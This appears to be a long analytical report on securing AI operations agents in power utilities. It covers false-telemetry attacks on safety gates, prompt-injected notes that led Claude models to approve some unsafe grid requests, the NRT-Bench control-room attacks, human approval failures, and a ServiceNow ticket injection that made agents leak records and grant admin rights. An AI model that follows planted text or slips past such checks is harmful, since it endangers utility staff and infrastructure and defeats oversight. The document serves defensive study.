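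The experiment used two separate models of a standard 123-bus feeder with 26 solar systems. One represented the real grid, and only the scoring software had full access to it. The agent and the gate both used the other, the operator's model, which was built from utility records and incoming measurements. This avoids the main weakness of Rafy's first test, because the scoring will show when the gate is wrong.

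Utilities measure voltage at only a few points on a feeder. A program called a state estimator works out the most likely voltages everywhere else, and bad-data tests flag readings that conflict with the rest. Solar systems report through their manufacturers' cloud services, and few other measurements overlap with those reports. Someone who controls that channel can therefore shift the estimate without conflicting much with other readings.

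Xia tested several gates on a total of 1,654 requests. A gate that combined a full AC power-flow model with bad-data tests would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in the attack set if it had received true data, but it approved 95% of them when the solar data was falsified. This is the shared-evidence failure defined earlier, and the other rows in the table show what did and did not reduce it.

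| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with true data |
|---|---|---|
| Network model with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Solar readings requested again and used in place of the estimate | 82% | 18% |
| Independent meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
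| Independent meters used in place of the estimate (the anchored check) | 3% | 21% |
| Anchored check plus a small trial step | 3% | 22% |

Widening the safety margin, the usual engineering response to doubtful data, failed here. An attacker who knows the margin can choose values that fall just inside it, and the 1% margin rejected every safe request while still approving 22% of the unsafe ones. Asking the solar systems for their readings again helped little because the attacker controlled those replies too. A supervisor who rereads the altered bulletin is likewise relying on information the attacker controls.

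### The anchored check

The most effective gates used electricity meters at customers' premises and at the solar systems' connection points. Their readings reach the utility by a separate route, so an attacker who controls the solar makers' cloud services can't change them. The gate picks the four metered points where it predicts the largest voltage rise, and at each point j it requires

y_j + Δv_j ≤ V_max

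where y_j is the meter reading, Δv_j is the rise that the network model predicts from the request, and V_max is the limit.

In an invented example, a house on a 120-volt supply has an upper limit of 126 volts. Its true voltage is 125.0 volts, but falsified solar data have lowered the estimate to 124.0. Lifting the caps would add 1.5 volts. The ordinary gate adds this to the estimate, gets 125.5 and approves the request. The anchored check adds it to the meter reading of 125.0, gets 126.5 and rejects the request.

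The comparison gate, which approved 58%, had the same meter reading but used it only to check whether the estimate was plausible. Xia assumed that meters typically have a fixed error of 0.3%, or nearly 0.4 volts in this example. A discrepancy of a volt might stand out, but an attacker can often succeed with a smaller one. The anchored check doesn't need to detect tampering, because it leaves the falsified voltage out of the sum.

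Feeding the four readings into the state estimator also worked less well than the anchored check. When Xia set both gates to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of the unsafe ones and the anchored check approved 8%. The estimator weighed the meter readings as just a few more measurements alongside the falsified ones, and they moved the attacked estimate only about a sixth of the way back. Giving all solar data much less weight closed most of the gap, but this requires deciding in advance which source to distrust.

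Meter error explains why the gate with the trial step rejected 22% of safe requests. If a request would really take the voltage to 125.8 volts and the meter reads 0.3 volts too high, the check gives 126.1 and the request is rejected. Xia placed every safe request within 1% of the limit to make the test hard. The anchored check rejected 56% of those within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. A utility whose requests usually leave more room would have far fewer safe requests rejected.

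Adding meters involves a similar trade-off. With one meter, the gate approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved only 0.2% of unsafe requests but rejected 37% of safe ones, because each extra meter is another chance for an error to cross the limit.

### Fitted attacks and wrong records

The attacker in those tests had designed the false data to defeat the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker tailor false data to each gate, knowing all of the gate's settings but not the meter readings. These attacks got 87% of unsafe requests through the anchored check with the trial step. The meter readings were still true, but the network model calculated the predicted rise, Δv, partly from the solar systems' reports, so the attacker could make the rise look too small.

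Xia closed this route by calculating the rise from the export caps the operator had set. After the change, fitted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through the gate, compared with 78% through the estimator with added meters. The remaining failures were mostly small, and the gate approved 1.7% of requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. The 20% figure is still the more useful one for a utility facing a capable intruder, and it may be too low because the attacker chose from a fixed list of 18 attacks. A person with more time could look for others.

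Wrong records were harder to deal with than false telemetry. Most feeders carry power on three conductors, called phases, and a household solar system usually connects to one of them. Utility records often name the wrong one. The model then predicts the voltage rise on the wrong phase, and meter readings don't reveal the mistake because the meters' phase labels come from the same records. When the records listed one solar system on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the anchored check approved 28%.

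In the trial step, the gate carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the change at the meters with the change the model predicted. Together with the anchored check, this step reduced unsafe approvals to 12%. Many of the remaining errors got past the quarter-size trial, which often changed the voltage too little to stand out from the noise.

This matters for the example transformer, where the main defence against a false limit was a rating entered in the maintenance system. If an engineer copied that rating from the bulletin, or from the nameplate of the neighbouring unit, the gate will have the same error. A utility can't run a trial step by switching off half the fans without taking some of the risk it wants to avoid, but it can compare past oil temperatures with past loads, which would at least expose a badly wrong rating.

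### Claude models in front of the gate

The results so far do not depend on who makes the request. Xia also ran the experiment with three current language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, acting as the agent. The models could run the state estimator, predict the effect of a request, read up to twelve meters and carry out one small trial step. They could then approve all or part of the request, reject it or refer it to a person. The study consisted of 1,500 runs on 150 cases and cost $61 in model fees.

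Xia had expected the models to fail as the ordinary gate did, because their tools gave them the same falsified estimate, but they did much better. Depending on the model, they read meters in 89% to 100% of runs without being told to, noticed readings above the estimate, and cut back or refused the request. With false solar data and no added text, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation, while a simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every request.

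Xia then added a note from the company that manages the solar systems, saying verification was unnecessary. The note arrived as data, like the intruder's line in the cooling-fan ticket. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Opus approved none. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar systems in the request and none where the model had predicted the largest rise. Sonnet's approval is more worrying for log reviewers than Haiku's two, because twelve meter readings look like a careful check.

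Wrong phase records caused five more violations in 69 unsafe requests. Xia put the checking rules in the prompt, which lowered Haiku's violations from four to one but raised Sonnet's from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Some of the unsafe approvals followed the written rules correctly, because rules short enough to state in a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

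When Xia applied the gate to the models' decisions, the eight violations from the note and the phase errors fell to one. The gate reduced the power released only slightly because the models were already cautious. When the request was safe and the data were true, the models allowed only 68% to 76% of the power that could have been released, while the trusting script followed by the gate allowed 96%.

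A further study gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version its use was optional, and in the other an approval took effect only if the gate had passed exactly those settings. When it was optional, Haiku used the gate in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests in each case, Haiku had 10 violations with the optional gate and 12 with the mandatory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Almost all the violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly passed, mostly because of phase errors.

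Enforcement protects against an agent that skips the check, which these two models rarely did. A script that never called the checker caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, although the mandatory version also released no power. A utility can't assume that the next model its supplier installs will run the check as reliably, or that the same model will keep doing so after an attacker finds a more persuasive note. Xia tested one model family, and the notes did not adapt to the models' replies.

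### A control room staffed by language models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied persistent attackers in a simulated nuclear control room where language models filled all five operating roles. A senior operator had final authority, two others ran the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator did minor tasks, and a safety adviser reviewed decisions. Software classified each action by its potential impact, and serious actions needed approval from a simulated desk.

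The attacker could send up to ten messages in a session and received a summary of the effects after each. Messages could come from an outsider sending notices and work requests, an impostor claiming to be management or maintenance staff, a vendor sending advisories or draft procedures, or another agent that the attacker had taken over. Several of these message types closely resemble a utility's tickets and bulletins. An attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so the score didn't depend on a model's judgment of the conversation.

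Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. The share of sessions that ended with the loss of a safety function ranged from 8.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 12.1% for Gemma 4 26B. When the attacker wrote fresh messages for each model, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 37.5% of sessions and GPT-5.4-mini in 23.7%, whereas Haiku had done better than GPT-5.4-mini in the replay. The two tests used different sessions as well as different methods, but a utility should still be wary of ranking models by their resistance to recorded attacks.

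In the replay, 50 sessions defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely separate weaknesses, and suggest that a panel of different models might block attacks that any one of them would miss. Random failure would explain the results equally well. If each model had failed at random at its measured rate, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one model and almost none would have defeated all four. Running each session several times on each model would show whether the failures repeat. Without that test, a panel of different models may be no better than asking one model four times.

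The effect of extra safeguards varied by model. The researchers could switch on ten further checks, such as requiring a second person's agreement or a citation from a procedure. With all ten on and the plant running normally, adding the safety adviser reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 15 of 72 sessions to one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, successful attacks rose from 24 to 31. That increase could be due to chance, but the adviser clearly protected Haiku far less than GPT-5.4-mini. Judging by the logs, this is probably because the adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and Haiku's adviser approved many requests from impostors that GPT-5.4-mini's adviser vetoed.

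The plant was a text simulation, and Lee and colleagues caution that the largest differences, including this one, need to be confirmed with repeated runs. Even so, a supplier that offers a second language model as an independent reviewer needs to show, using the two models the utility will run, that the reviewer rejects requests the first model accepts.

### Enforcing approval in a transmission control room

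Some rules don't require a judgement about physics, and software can enforce these without exception. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for a model of the Greek transmission network and placed a layer of ordinary software between the language model and its nine tools. The layer enforces four rules:

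- Only tools on an approved list can run.
- The assistant can take no more than a set number of steps, normally five.
- Any tool with side effects needs an operator's approval.
- Every number in the results block of an answer comes from the network software or the checked request, and the language model can't type it.

For each approval, the layer issues a single-use token tied to the user, the session, the tool and its exact input values. The token expires after five minutes by default. As with the task-bound permissions described earlier, an approval for one line can't be used for another.

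All four rules held in 1,416 runs with four different language models. The tests included attacks, though only one of the 118 tasks hid hostile text in data that a tool returned. Without the layer, one of the models carried out all 45 actions that needed approval, and the software supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. Most of the 45 actions were ordinary requests from the operator, and nothing else blocked them once the researchers had removed the approval step, so the figure doesn't measure how easily an attacker could fool the model.

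The three tools that needed approval only ran a simulated line outage or started a forecast, so the experiment tested the approval mechanism without putting the simulated network at risk. The test software approved every proposal automatically. In three runs, the assistant proposed to study one line when the operator had asked for two. The layer correctly held those proposals for approval, but a person would have had to notice the missing line to catch the error.

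Tracing a number to its source also doesn't ensure that it's the right number. In some runs, the assistant answered a question about expected demand with a generation forecast. The figure was genuine and correctly labeled, but an operator in a hurry could still have misread it. The layer flagged missing and wildly implausible measurements, but such a check would have had little to flag in Xia's attack because the false readings were plausible.

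### Benchmarks without an attacker

Two related benchmarks measure whether agents can do engineering work when nobody interferes. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of line outages on a 39-bus network. Each agent could calculate the effects of only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before submitting a list of 20. Hidden software then recalculated everything, and an evidence log recorded which of the listed pairs the agent had checked.

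GPT-5.5 found 30% of the twenty worst pairs on average, while a short script that checked the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. Command-R, an open-weight model, found some severe cases but submitted a report in only about one run in eight. A person who read only the final reports would have missed them, which is a good reason to log the agent's work as well as its answers.

The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's checked and submitted list. This is sensible to measure because an omission can hurt someone as easily as a wrong command. In the pilot, however, the rate could never fall below 62%, because there were 52 dangerous cases and the list had room for only 20. A utility that adopted the measure would have to let the agent report every danger it found.

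*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) covers the seconds after a disturbance, when voltages and generators may swing out of control. In one task, an agent had to repair a faulty model of a solar plant by changing only four settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs and Haiku 4.5 in nine. A repair that changes any other setting counts as a failure, even if the plant then passes every test. A maintenance agent that closes a ticket by an unauthorised route should also be counted as failing.

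Neither benchmark includes an attacker, and Xia points out that the steady-state benchmark never corrupts the agent's evidence. High scores would show that an agent is useful but provide little evidence about whether it is safe to connect.

Public facilities for harder tests are starting to appear. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and agents in power systems and OT. It extends Mjölnir, a testbed that the Department of Energy (2026) launched in April to help utilities and their suppliers assess the security and reliability of AI models. Few utilities could build such a facility, and none can safely test attacks on its own control room. Xia cites work in which language-model agents planned coordinated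 attacks on an industrial testbed.

### Access requests and work orders

The gates in these experiments checked changes to generators, lines, loads and solar export caps, control actions in a simulated reactor, and requests to run a simulation or forecast. None of them checked a request for site access, a remote session or the release of a work order. *NRT-Bench* includes work requests, but only as messages that an attacker can send. Watson and colleagues had models write work orders from falsified sources, but studied the documents without following an order through a maintenance system to a crew.

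The existing gates would not transfer easily to maintenance and access requests. An order to inspect the transformer while it is in service changes no switch or generator setting. TwinGridShield would calculate the same line flows before and after the order, all within their limits, and would have no basis for rejecting it. A remote session also changes nothing on the network when the supervisor grants it, and the harm depends on what the visitor does later.

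A gate for these requests would have to rely mainly on records, such as the list of contracted vendors, the equipment ratings and the clearances in force. Before the attacker began to adapt, Xia's gate handled wrong records worst, approving 12% of unsafe requests under phase errors compared with 3% under false telemetry. Its two remedies have rough equivalents at the example utility. A supervisor can call the vendor on a number from the signed contract, which an intruder can't change by editing a ticket. The supervisor can also grant ten minutes of read-only access before allowing any changes, but a patient intruder would get past this check by behaving well for the ten minutes.

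A utility could test such a gate without a grid simulator by copying its maintenance and access systems, keeping a hidden list of the true vendors and limits, and giving the agent a mix of genuine and altered tickets and bulletins. It would count how many wrong sessions and work orders got through and how many legitimate ones the gate refused. The test would need real supervisors as well as real software, because at most utilities a person still makes the final decision on access.

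## Whether human approval stops a bad request

Most proposals for operations agents require a person to approve a request before it takes effect, and official guidance often recommends the same. At the example utility, the two supervisors and the system operator approve requests, so they determine p₅, the chance that nobody stops a bad request. In studies of people in similar positions, that chance varies widely with who is reviewing, how hard the check is and how many requests came before.

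### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a supervisor might approve an inspection because the agent wrongly reports that the load is below the limit. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A supervisor might overlook a second crew working nearby because the agent's request didn't mention one.

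In the standard review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A memo telling supervisors to read requests carefully would therefore probably achieve little, especially during a storm, when they are also dealing with outages.

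### Experiments with wrong advice

Some of the largest effects of wrong suggestions on human reviewers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A supervisor who has approved an agent's sound work orders for months has far more reason to trust it than the radiologists had after ten correct suggestions.

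Pathologists deferred much less in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They showed clear automation bias in about 7% of cases, and AI assistance improved their performance overall. They were reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right. Making their own assessment first may have protected them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. The two medical studies also measured different things, so the difference between their results is hard to interpret.

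Experience usually helps people resist wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public on an easy identification task. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors were misled less often than people recruited online. But when the AI supplied only a written explanation, the tutors and the online recruits did not differ significantly. An operations agent's summary is also a written explanation, and a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

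In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a list of possible diagnoses that a language model had actually generated. The list helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work.

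*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to approving an agent's actions. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They had no special training and spent about eight seconds on each decision, so this is respectable evidence in favour of approval.

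People refused more often when an action looked intrusive. About 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. A work order to inspect a transformer with a real alarm looks less intrusive than the public post and more like the phone call.

Another group in the experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing whether the assistant could take each kind of action freely, never, or only after asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions the assistant asked about. This design blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Participants reported feeling highly in control under every design, so a utility can't judge its approval step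 by asking supervisors whether they feel in control.

### Approval prompts in a coding agent

Field data come mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when asked about a whole course of action, though some of those rejections were probably about style or approach rather than danger.

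Anthropic measured attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. If people and the checker had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. A tired reviewer may therefore add very little after a good automated check.

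Anthropic responded by replacing most approval prompts with this checker. It introduced the feature, auto mode, in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. The checker is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the checker blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

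In an early test, the checker let through 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to more than the user meant. A checker could similarly mistake an approved order to inspect a fan controller for consent to a vendor's remote session.

Anthropic sells the product, and inattentive testers made its checker look better. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A switching step is much more like one of those changes than an ordinary coding command.

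These results raise the earlier estimate of a 1% success rate for the ticket attack, which assumed that the supervisor approves one bad request in five. The attack would succeed 2% of the time if the supervisor had the same miss rate as Yan's participants, and 4.3% of the time if the supervisor had the same miss rate as the coding testers.

### How far this applies to trained operators

None of these studies measured how often a system operator or maintenance planner approves a false request from a language-model agent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. It suggests that many other participants had no incentive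 to check properly. A supervisor responsible for a crew's safety has a strong incentive to check, so the 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for a utility.

Experiments in industrial settings do not settle whether human approval stops a bad request. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and gave one group of 23 participants AI decision support. But most of its 92 participants were chemical engineering students, and it used the AI group to measure the benefits of support. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measured how far people intended to rely on a language-model interface in industrial tasks, but not whether they accepted wrong advice from it. There is also little experience from real control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support for transmission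 operators as still in its infancy.

In research unrelated to AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has shown how to close such a gap. It ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator to see whether the findings held. A similar study for operations agents would give working supervisors a realistic mix of sound and altered requests over a full shift. Until someone runs one, a utility has to assume that its supervisors perform somewhere between the coding testers and the pathologists, a range too wide to support a safety claim.

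### Stronger forms of approval that utilities already use

Utility workers already check each other's work in ways that usually require more than agreement. When they repeat a switching order word for word, they can catch a misheard switch number or an order meant for someone else, but not a false limit that both people repeat accurately. An agent that files its requests through software skips this exchange. A utility could restore part of it by having the approver type the vendor account and session length instead of pressing a button. Someone who has to type "48 hours" for a two-hour job is more likely to notice the mismatch.

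In independent verification, a second person works out the answer without knowing what the first person found. This catches one person's slip or misreading. If two reviewers each miss 40% of bad requests, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, and their failures are independent, both miss only 16%. If the second reviewer reads the same screen or starts from the first one's conclusion, the share that both miss stays closer to 40%. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams, which is a reason to have the reviewers use separate sources as well as work separately.

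Checks at the equipment can catch a mistake in any earlier document because they measure the equipment directly. A crew that tests a line before touching it will discover that it is live even if every form describes it as dead. The in-service inspection in the bulletin attack involves no such test, but the utility could require the crew to check the nameplate for the equipment's rating without fans and compare it with the load before switching the fans off. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly recommend training OT staff to validate AI output with temperature or voltage readings, or with their own senses. A remote session may have nobody at the equipment, so it needs a stronger check beforehand.

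Requiring someone other than the requester to approve a request stops the agent, or anyone with a single stolen login, from completing it alone. This can't help if the approver is misled. It may even weaken checking if the technician expects the supervisor to verify a limit and the supervisor assumes the technician already has.

At Snohomish County PUD, the system operator prepares the switching order from the worker's request, and so has to think through each step. An agent that drafts the steps could accidentally remove this additional protection, because the operator would then only review them, and reviewers are prone to automation bias. The operator could instead write the order first and have software compare it with the agent's draft. This would lose most of the time the agent saves, but seems worthwhile when a mistake can kill someone.

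### An approval screen for the altered bulletin

Suppose the utility has turned off automatic release for the agent's orders. Someone with an administrator's login changes the load limit for running without fans from 60% to 80% in the indexed passage, but not in the original file. The maintenance supervisor receives an order to inspect the fan controller with the transformer in service and its fans off. In its summary, the agent gives the load as 72%, below the 80% limit, and cites revision 4 of the maker's bulletin. The supervisor opens the citation and sees the altered passage with 80% highlighted.

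This is a shared-evidence failure with a person as the gate, so the screen needs information from outside the passage.

| Line to add | What it would show in this case | When it would fail to expose a false limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | The maker's signed file gives 60% | The maker's own figure was wrong |
| Revision | Revision 4 is current | Someone altered the current revision, as here |
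| Author of the last change | An administrator's login, not the indexing program | The intruder used an approved login |
| Change since last approval | The limit went from 60% to 80% | The figure was already wrong when staff first approved it |
| Independent reading | The nameplate gives 60% without fans | An engineer copied the recorded rating from the bulletin |

The revision line would expose the more common mistake of using an old manual, but it doesn't help against this attack. The independent reading has to check the limit, because that is the value in doubt. A second load meter would confirm the 72% and make the supervisor more confident without testing the limit.

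The line showing the change should probably be the most prominent, because it lets the reviewer check the request by comparing two numbers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but they can otherwise increase it. Rejecting an order should also take no more effort than approving it, because effort discouraged corrections in the 2,784-person experiment.

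The screen could first show the supervisor the job, the load and the nameplate, along with the question of whether the transformer can stay in service. It would show the agent's conclusion only after the supervisor answers. Anthropic found that its automated checker also did better without the agent's account. With tool results hidden, however, the checker could no longer distinguish values the agent had found from values it had invented. A supervisor's screen should therefore leave out the agent's argument at first but include the recorded origin of every value. Xia attaches such records to each tool result so that staff can compare the agent's report with the gate's evidence.

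### A hundred requests per shift

If the supervisor received 100 requests in a 12-hour shift and properly checking the five lines took six minutes per request, the checks would fill ten hours. At eight seconds per decision, as in Yan's experiment, they would take only 13 minutes, but nobody can compare a bulletin with a nameplate in eight seconds.

Bad requests would also be rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the supervisor sees one every ten shifts. At the refusal rates in Yan's experiment, the supervisor would refuse about 59 good requests over those ten shifts and have a 60% chance of refusing the bad one. About 99% of refusals would therefore be mistaken, and complaints from planners would push the supervisor to approve more requests.

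The utility could instead send fewer requests to a person and allow more time for each. Let N be the number of requests a year, h the share that is harmful, s the share of harmful requests that reach a person, and c the share of those that the person refuses. If nothing else stops the rest, the number of harmful requests that get through is

missed = N × h × (1 − s × c)

With one such shift a day, N is 36,500 and about 37 requests a year are harmful. The first two rows below use measured refusal rates, and the last two use invented ones. Checking 20 requests for six minutes each would take two hours of the shift.

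| Arrangement | Harmful requests that reach a person (s) | Share refused (c) | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at all 100, coding testers' rate | 100% | 13.6% | 32 |
| Quick look at all 100, rate from Yan's experiment | 100% | 59.6% | 15 |
| Proper check of 20, good sorting | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Proper check of 20, poor sorting | 50% | 80% | 22 |

Selective review works better than the quick look in Yan's experiment only if the sorting sends at least three quarters of the harmful requests to a person. The sorting can't rely on the agent's own label, because the altered bulletin leads the agent to classify a dangerous job as a routine inspection. Fixed rules could instead send a supervisor every remote session and every job that switches off cooling or protection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, found that users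 also cared whether they could undo an action. It would be sensible to sort requests on that basis too.

An attacker can choose a busy shift, when the supervisor has already handled dozens of requests, so the average refusal rate for bad requests may overstate how often a supervisor would stop the attack. The utility can measure its own rate by occasionally inserting a test request with a wrong account or limit, and cancelling it automatically if the supervisor approves it. It would need to run some tests late in a shift and during storms.

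## What deployed systems, disclosed flaws and incidents show

Companies already sell office software with agents that can change records in response to a ticket, and security researchers have repeatedly steered such agents with an email, a file or a ticket. Utilities appear more cautious in the cases they have described publicly. Two power organisations in California have published details of assistants that search documents and advise staff but don't start work.

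### Two assistants that search and advise

Utilities' interest in software that can read their manuals predates today's agents. In March 2023, EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, was studying whether language software could reorganise vendors' manuals for substation devices, partly so that staff could query them when troubleshooting. It thought uses of AI in OT security might be a couple of years away.

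In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced a document assistant, made by the start-up Atomic Canyon, for its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. It was reportedly the first generative AI installed on site at an American nuclear plant (World Nuclear News, *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*, 2024). According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), PG&E estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching records and procedures. The first users could search only public regulatory documents, of which Atomic Canyon had downloaded about 53 million pages. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025 so that the assistant could search and summarise them too.

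This assistant only reads information, which is the first of the five stages. A PG&E vice president compared it to a copilot and said it was not a decision-maker. It runs on computers at the plant without cloud access, to keep internal documents on site. That also makes it much harder for an attacker to use hostile text to extract documents, as happened in several of the office attacks described below.

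Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, argued that the search carries little risk because a worker who doesn't find something can go back to the old way of searching. That works when the search returns nothing, but a fluent, wrong summary gives the worker no reason to look further. The planned second phase also uses optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text and can misread a digit. If it read a 60 as an 80, it would put the same false limit in the document store as the altered bulletin did, with no attacker involved. The scanned page would still show the right figure, so a worker who opened it could catch the error.

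The state-appointed committee that reviews safety at Diablo Canyon learned of the deal from the press, visited twice, and reported no safety concerns. Its conclusion applies to a search tool, so a version that raised work orders would need a new review. Executives told Utility Dive that the software could eventually play a more direct part in building and operating plants.

The second assistant helps with work closer to authorising maintenance. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid, receives hundreds of requests a day to take lines or generators out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* describes Genie, a tool built by the software company OATI that helps staff check these requests. One agent reads each request and any attached free-text notes, and flags possible discrepancies. Another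 compares the request with past outages. A third drafts nightly summaries for the departments that review them. In July 2025, CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to add the tool to the outage application by December.

CAISO describes Genie's suggestions as advisory. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that Genie can recommend next steps but operators keep final authority. The vendor, OATI, makes a broader claim in *Latitude Media*, a post on its website that credits Genie with automating complex tasks, including the validation of outage records. Both descriptions could be accurate, since software can automate a check without approving the request. A utility considering a similar product would learn more from a list of the records the product's account can change.

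Genie reads text written by outside organisations, because transmission owners, generating companies and utilities submit the requests. It cannot approve outages, but a misleading note in a request might cause it to fail to flag a discrepancy. An operator who had come to rely on the flags could then miss the problem, which is the error of omission described earlier. CAISO's first measure of success is the time operators save. That measure would improve if Genie missed discrepancies, because operators would have fewer flags to investigate, so CAISO needs a second measure, such as the share of deliberately inserted bad requests that staff catch.

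Neither assistant, as described in 2025, could start maintenance or grant access. Other operators may have gone further since. Robert M. Lee, who heads the OT security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that some operators are exploring agentic AI in battery, solar and wind farms, and that early adopters are moving AI into the control of physical processes. He gives no names or numbers, so his article is evidence of interest but not of how many utilities have such agents in service.

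### Service software whose agents can write

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage tickets and service requests, and its Now Assist agents can read and change records. One ready-made agent could read, create and update records in any table derived from the system's general task table, according to AppOmni, which sells security products for such software. A utility could buy an agent with these powers without writing any code.

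An administrator can set each of an agent's tools to supervised mode, where the user confirms every action, or autonomous mode, where nobody does. Another setting, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run autonomously if any one of them does. Like the automatic release of routine work orders at the example utility, this setting could remove an approval step that everyone believed was there.

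### A ticket that borrowed an administrator's permissions

In 2025 Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, tested whether text in a ticket could manipulate ServiceNow's agents. He created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and had that user open a ticket whose description asked for the contents of a restricted one. When an administrator later had an agent categorise the user's ticket, the agent followed the planted text. A second agent then read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

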